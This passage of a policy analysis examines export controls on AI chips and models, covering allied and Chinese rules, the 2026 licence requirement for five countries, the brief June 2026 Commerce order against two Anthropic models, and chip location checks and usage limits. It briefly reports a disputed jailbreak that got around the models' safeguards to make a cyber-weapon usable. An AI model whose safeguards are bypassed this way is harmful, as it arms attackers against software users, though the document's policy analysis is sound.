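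Taiwan matters more than the other governments because its factories make most of the advanced chips. In early 2025, CSIS reported that no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and semiconductor companies as the United States had. That June, Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers, so its exporters now need a Taiwanese licence to supply them.

South Korea is similarly important for high-bandwidth memory, since two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. In December 2024 the United States applied its foreign direct product rule to Korean memory and chipmaking equipment and, according to CSIS, left open an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

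Few allies have written their own rules for AI chips, partly because American law already covers an Nvidia processor in Rotterdam or Osaka. An ally that lists the chip gains little except the power to enforce the restriction itself. That power is useful because, without a listing, local customs officers may have no grounds to stop a chip bound for Shenzhen unless they have evidence of a forbidden use, even though the shipment breaks American law.

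### China's dual-use law and rare earths

China has copied much of the American system. Its 2020 Export Control Law allows the government to require licenses for unlisted items that might endanger "national security or national interests". CSIS notes that these terms are largely undefined. An October 2024 regulation added an equivalent of the US Entity List, and Beijing can now apply its controls to particular countries and to goods outside China.

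Chinese law also defines dual-use items to include services as well as goods and technologies. Beijing could therefore treat the rental of computing power itself as a dual-use item, whereas BIS had to attach a condition to the hardware.

So far, China has used these powers mainly on minerals. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. On 9 October it announced controls on five more, along with a rule that foreign-made products could need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value.

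Under that rule, a German company's $1,000 motor would have met the threshold for control if it contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for the same motor would be $250 of controlled American parts. China also planned to review applications case by case when the rare earths were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

Rare earths fit the definition of dual-use at least as well as AI chips do, because both electric cars and guided missiles use rare-earth magnets. But the timing suggests China was retaliating as well as guarding against military use. After President Trump and President Xi reached a truce, China suspended the October measures for a year. A trade deal would not normally remove a military danger, though the same argument could apply to Washington's decision on the H200.

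Besides holding up the H200, China has restricted purchases of other American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. These limits help China's chipmakers, but they also reflect a reasonable fear of relying on a supplier that a foreign government can cut off.

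### A licence requirement for five countries

A separate part of the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Unlike the data-centre control, this requirement applies regardless of who uses the chips or how many they use. A Brazilian university that wants one server with eight H100s would therefore need a licence unless an exception applied, even if every user was Brazilian.

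The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and threatens them with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if monthly reports are filed. The reports cover the equipment, its processing power, the quantities and the recipients, according to Queiroz (2026) in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. If an American-owned company and a Brazilian one planned identical data centres in São Paulo for Brazilian customers, the American-owned company would get its chips after some paperwork, while the Brazilian one would have to wait for a decision in Washington and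 might be refused.

The difference has a security reason, since American courts and officials can more easily enforce rules against an American parent company. But American ownership is a poor guide to whether chips will be diverted. Prosecutors in the largest alleged smuggling case accuse people at Super Micro, an American company. Monthly reports from a Brazilian operator would be at least as useful, and BIS could have offered the same terms to any company willing to accept inspections.

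BIS has not publicly explained why Brazil is on the list. Queiroz notes that the rule identifies no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of a particular diversion there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely explanation is a project at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to a ByteDance data centre in Ceará.

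If that is the reason, the new requirement adds less than it seems to. ByteDance already needed a licence to buy the chips itself, and the data-centre control covers large rentals to it. The Brazilian requirement mainly adds the smaller rentals and recommender systems that BIS chose to leave out of the data-centre control. Those would be odd reasons to put a whole country under licence.

### How the five governments reacted

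None of the five governments has told its companies to defy the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has 117 approved projects. Johari also asked for clarification on services to third parties, and said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips and could not simply accuse them.

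In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. It used a provision for unlisted goods because the chips were not yet on its list of strategic items. The permit applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it could help catch smugglers, but it would not affect an operator in Johor that rented its chips to a company in Shenzhen.

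The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a harder line on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept it for companies from China or anywhere else. BIS's summary of the November rule describes a different condition, on chips coming into Malaysia. Anwar may have been referring to a separate part of the negotiations, so his statement is weak evidence that Malaysia has accepted or rejected the rule.

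A spokesperson for Singapore responded that the country does not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and Singapore and the United States agreed within days to follow up on arrangements for it, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports.

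Singapore's home affairs ministry also complains that American investigators gave little help with its smuggling inquiries despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If that is accurate, the United States is penalising Singapore for diversion while withholding evidence that might help to stop it.

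A Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks without processors. Ang says this suggests the chips were never installed there.

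Brazil's government is assessing the effects of the US chip restriction, according to *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). In the week the rule was announced, Brazil also asked the World Trade Organization to investigate new American tariffs, and President Trump said he had demanded that the Philippines stop buying Brazilian food. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) treats the three disputes together. The timing makes it hard for Brazil to distinguish the security measure from a trade measure.

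### American rules for data centres on foreign soil

The sovereignty objection is that a data centre in Ceará stands on Brazilian land, uses Brazilian electricity and is subject to Brazilian law. On this view, if Brazil allows it to serve a Chinese company, American officials should not be able to forbid that by classifying its chips as dual-use. Queiroz also sees a contradiction in Brazil's policy, because the country wants independent AI capacity but has to build it with processors that another government can withhold.

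The United States replies that its technology comes with conditions. BIS says the country wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while preventing uses that threaten US security. A government that may refuse a sale may also set conditions on it, and buyers can read the regulations before deciding whether to buy American chips.

This is a good answer for chips an operator buys from now on. It is weaker for chips installed before November, because the operator bought them under different rules and now needs permission to keep a large Chinese customer. Operators' freedom to buy elsewhere is also limited while Chinese suppliers have so few AI chips to export.

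European governments made the same objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so their origin gives a state no jurisdiction over people abroad. Washington withdrew the measure within five months. The dispute shows that allies can resist controls that harm them enough, although it did not settle the law and the United States has since extended its claims much further.

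China's rare-earth rule relies on an argument the United States also makes, that a country can impose conditions on its materials even after they enter foreign factories. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called the rule a "power grab". He could fairly object to its 0.1 per cent threshold, which would have covered an enormous range of goods. But he could not consistently object to the principle, because BIS sets its own threshold at zero for some items.

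The threat to punish governments is harder to defend than the conditions on chips. An operator that breaks the terms of a sale may deserve to lose its supply. But if a government declines to enforce an American rule, import restrictions could fall on people who have never bought an AI chip, such as Malaysian glove makers or Brazilian coffee growers.

A better arrangement would reward host governments for doing the checking themselves. The United States set a precedent in 2024 by exempting countries with equivalent controls. Malaysia could require operators to report large rentals and share the records with BIS, while keeping the power to decide under its own law. Singapore's talks on trusted access could produce a similar arrangement. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes two dilemmas for the region: which great power's technology to use and how to stop illegal diversion. Such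 an arrangement would help address diversion, but it would push a host country further towards American technology.

### Whether tiered access rations development

Critics also argue that sorting countries into tiers limits development, because poorer countries need computing power for hospitals, universities and local companies, and how much they can get depends on their relations with Washington. The Diffusion Rule's national quotas were the clearest example, but they never took effect.

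The current system less clearly ranks countries by wealth. Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is on the new list, while Kenya and Ghana are not. With the worldwide requirement gone, many poor countries can buy AI chips without an American licence, provided the buyer has no parent company in an embargoed country. For most of them, a lack of money and electricity is likely to be a greater obstacle than BIS's rules.

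Some poor countries are still restricted for reasons unrelated to AI. Haiti is under a US arms embargo, so a hospital there would need a licence for a server of H100s. The hospital is very unlikely to strengthen a foreign army, but the licensing delay could still lead a supplier to sell to someone else.

Brazil is the better test of the argument because it has the money and the projects. Its science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on AI computing capacity, which could require thousands of advanced processors. The rule does not block the purchase, but Queiroz notes that the government may still need American permission after it has found the budget and chosen a supplier. Local companies face the same uncertainty, unlike their American-owned competitors. Brazil could therefore end up with many data centres that it has little control over.

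Even that outcome is not assured, because President Trump has also said, according to Galão, that he intends to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, and has threatened to tax those that continue. If he stops them, the exemption for American companies will be worth much less, and Brazil's own firms could need a licence to build while the exempt companies have been told not to build there.

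## Controls on models, on uses and inside chips

A chip licence takes effect before anyone has trained a model on the chip or misused that model. A government could instead wait and control the trained model, or restrict particular uses of computing power. It could also require manufacturers to build in restrictions that would keep working after the chip is sold. The United States has twice tried to control models, the European Union requires licences for some exports because of their likely use in surveillance, and a bill before Congress would make companies track their chips.

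### A list entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep them private. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it chose to control weights because rivals can often find a model's basic design and code in public documents, or reconstruct them more easily than they could train new weights.

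Sending these weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies. BIS deliberately left out open-weight models. It also added no restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The rule would therefore not have stopped a company in Shenzhen from using a model remotely, even without a licence to obtain its weights.

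The entry would have limited cloud services too. Before buying chips under the exception for allies, a company had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. This limit was much looser than the one in the November 2026 rule. A customer with 760 H100s, just over the November threshold, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS formally removed in November 2026, so the entry was never tested in practice.

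The main problem with the rule on model weights would have been that weights are easy to copy. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 30,000 H100s take about 98 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the finished model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is one terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection can carry it in under 15 minutes. BIS cited the speed of copying as a reason to require licences for every destination, since a thief who takes weights from a friendly country can send them anywhere. But thieves do not apply for licences, so the rule's security conditions for storing weights abroad were more useful than its licence requirement.

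Open weights also limit what model controls can achieve, because controlling an American model does little once anyone can download an equally capable foreign one. Judging by how quickly Zhipu's open-weight model matched an American one at cyber-attacks, keeping the American weights secret delayed the spread of that capability by about five months.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

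Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber-weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

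Two weeks later, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models the next day.

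Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the kind of written notice that BIS can also use to stop sales of a chip such as the H20. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips going to China, but never to bar every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he gave:

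- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR**, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The second ground fits the stated worry about China and Russia, but not a ban that also covered a Canadian accountant. Both grounds also have the problem that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, under the position BIS had taken since 2009.

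To treat a foreigner's access inside the United States as an export, the government has to show a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt qualifies, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government's best reply is that access to a model makes distillation possible. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version. The Harvard Law Review concludes that the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release either.

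Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyber-attacks. That could justify blocking some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered whole models and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify any item for which they were necessary.

The law therefore gave the government a reasonable case for controlling the weights, including access by foreign employees who worked with them, but a poor one for banning ordinary use. Enforcing 4E091 would not have helped, because the entry did not restrict API access.

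The procedure was also in dispute. In a letter to the department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether any general version of the control would go through public comment and review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the June action had received no interagency review and required none (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

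### Whether models are a better target than chips

Models are more directly involved in harm than chips are, and the company running a model can see much more of how it is used. Anthropic could identify the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for cyber-attacks in 2025 because the group was sending its requests to Anthropic's servers. A developer can also refuse one kind of request or close one account without affecting other customers.

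Acting closer to the harm helps only if the government uses what it can see there to target its controls precisely, which the June order did not do. By Anderljung and Hazell's measure, the order was no better targeted than a total ban on chips. It even took the models away from American companies that might have used them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Model controls also work only if the model is American and runs on its developer's servers. Washington can order Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but it cannot make Zhipu withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Restricting the chips used to train Zhipu's next model may also fail, but the restriction takes effect before that model exists. Model controls are the better choice for dangerous abilities that only a few hosted American models have, but they cannot replace chip controls if the purpose is to limit what Chinese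 developers can train.

### Rules on surveillance, and one customer cut off

The EU's dual-use regulation has a catch-all clause that can require a licence for exporting items not on its control list. Suppose a company in Munich wants to sell a foreign police force an unlisted system for analysing intercepted phone traffic. If the authorities tell the company that the buyer may use the system for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the company needs a licence. If the company learns of such a purpose through its own checks, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one.

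The catch-all rule addresses harm much more directly than a limit on chip speed does, but it covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. Facial recognition software can qualify, according to the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, whereas a general-purpose AI chip or ordinary cloud storage would not. The rule also depends on what exporters know, so a company that investigates less will have less to report.

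Human rights due diligence covers more kinds of business. Under the UN's Guiding Principles of 2011, companies should look for harms linked to their products and services, use their influence to prevent them, and consider ending the business relationship if that fails. The principles are voluntary. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence is binding, but it mainly concerns suppliers. Its rules on what happens after a sale cover only the distribution, transport and storage of products, so they do not require a cloud provider to check how customers use its service.

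Microsoft restricted a military customer's cloud services in 2025 without an order from any export authority. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had used the system since 2022, and much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

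Microsoft could stop the service but could not see clearly how it was being used. Smith said that the reviewers had examined the company's own business records and messages, not the customer's content. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. By the time Microsoft acted, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had no way to keep the unit from finding another provider.

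Export controls would probably not have prevented this. The unit uploaded its own recordings to general-purpose storage, which is not a specially designed surveillance item. Even if the American remote access rule had existed, it would not have applied, because Israel is not under a US arms embargo. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that export controls need to be combined with other tools, and the Microsoft case supports that view. Requiring providers to investigate credible reports of abuse, with a regulator able to examine evidence in confidence, would have been more useful than adding another item to a control list.

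### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

**Maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be in Johor, but it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Network congestion can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore confirms that the chip is roughly where it should be, while a slow reply or none is only a reason to investigate.

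Nvidia already uses the method. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips and combines communication delays with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company made the tool compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud providers that specialise in AI chips. The tool verifies the chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

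That is a substantial start, but Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia chips in similar numbers. A smuggler who takes servers before they reach the data centre won't install the software, so someone has to compare the chips that report with the chips Nvidia sold. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also use another machine in Johor to respond in its place.

Even a perfect location check would not detect a rental, because a chip in Johor that a company in Shenzhen uses remotely is still where its owner said it would be. Location checks can help enforce licences for physical chips, but the remote access rule still depends on customer checks.

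### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind since May 2025. The original bill, in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), offered exporters the prospect of faster and larger shipments to trusted countries if smuggling became easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports a vote of 42 to 0.

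By then the committee had relaxed the timetable, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a first security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
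| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Commerce must | Commerce may, within two more years |

If the March version became law this month, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The first mechanism would not have to be inside the chip, because periodic audits of the data centre would count. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could arrange the servers beforehand. The objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by requiring unannounced audits.

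The industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

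The annual defence bill may make chip tracking a legal requirement. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on 8 December, which the House had not yet voted on, requires businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Commerce Department over the November rule, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

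### Limits on what a chip can do

A usage limit would go further than a location check. The chip would count its own operations and stop when it had used up a licensed allowance. A seller could, for example, license an H100 for about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, enough for a month at full speed, and renew the allowance only if the owner passed an inspection. A smuggled chip would stop working within weeks, without anyone having to find it.

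Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale with four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or production system exists, a standard that Nvidia's location tool appears to meet. Ansari puts on-chip metering at "requires R&D". The study compares three designs:

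- **Many small locks.** Thousands of security blocks sit across the chip, and each can shut off part of it. At 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Disabling one block achieves little, but all of them are physically exposed.
- **One guarded processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only one device, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
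- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations to help engineers find faults. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because firmware can reach them.

Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began now, the limits would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. By then, Chinese manufacturers may supply many of the buyers the limits were meant to restrain, and older chips would still have no meter.

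A meter also cannot show whether a chip is training a weather model or a weapons model, so a buyer with a large enough allowance could train whatever it liked. It would, however, make the chip more like a rental, which the seller can end.

Shut-off mechanisms carry a security risk. If a seller can disable a hospital's chips by withholding a licence, so can a hacker who steals the signing key or finds a flaw in the system. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access, and the project failed. The security risk is a serious argument against remote shut-off, but a much weaker one against a location check that can report where a chip is but not disable it. For the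 meters, Ansari recommends the approach nuclear inspectors take with seals, which is to make tampering evident to inspectors instead of trying to make it impossible.

Location checks raise a privacy problem. The March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, so that governments could later use it to verify compliance with an AI treaty. The record would also show where other countries' data centres are, which would be useful to spies and to anyone choosing targets in a war. Honest customers might accept reporting their chips' locations to Nvidia but object to the US government keeping a permanent record of them.

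Customers can respond to controls inside chips by buying elsewhere. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals to add tracking to exported chips. Nvidia could deny that its chips had a kill switch, but it could no longer do so if Congress required one.
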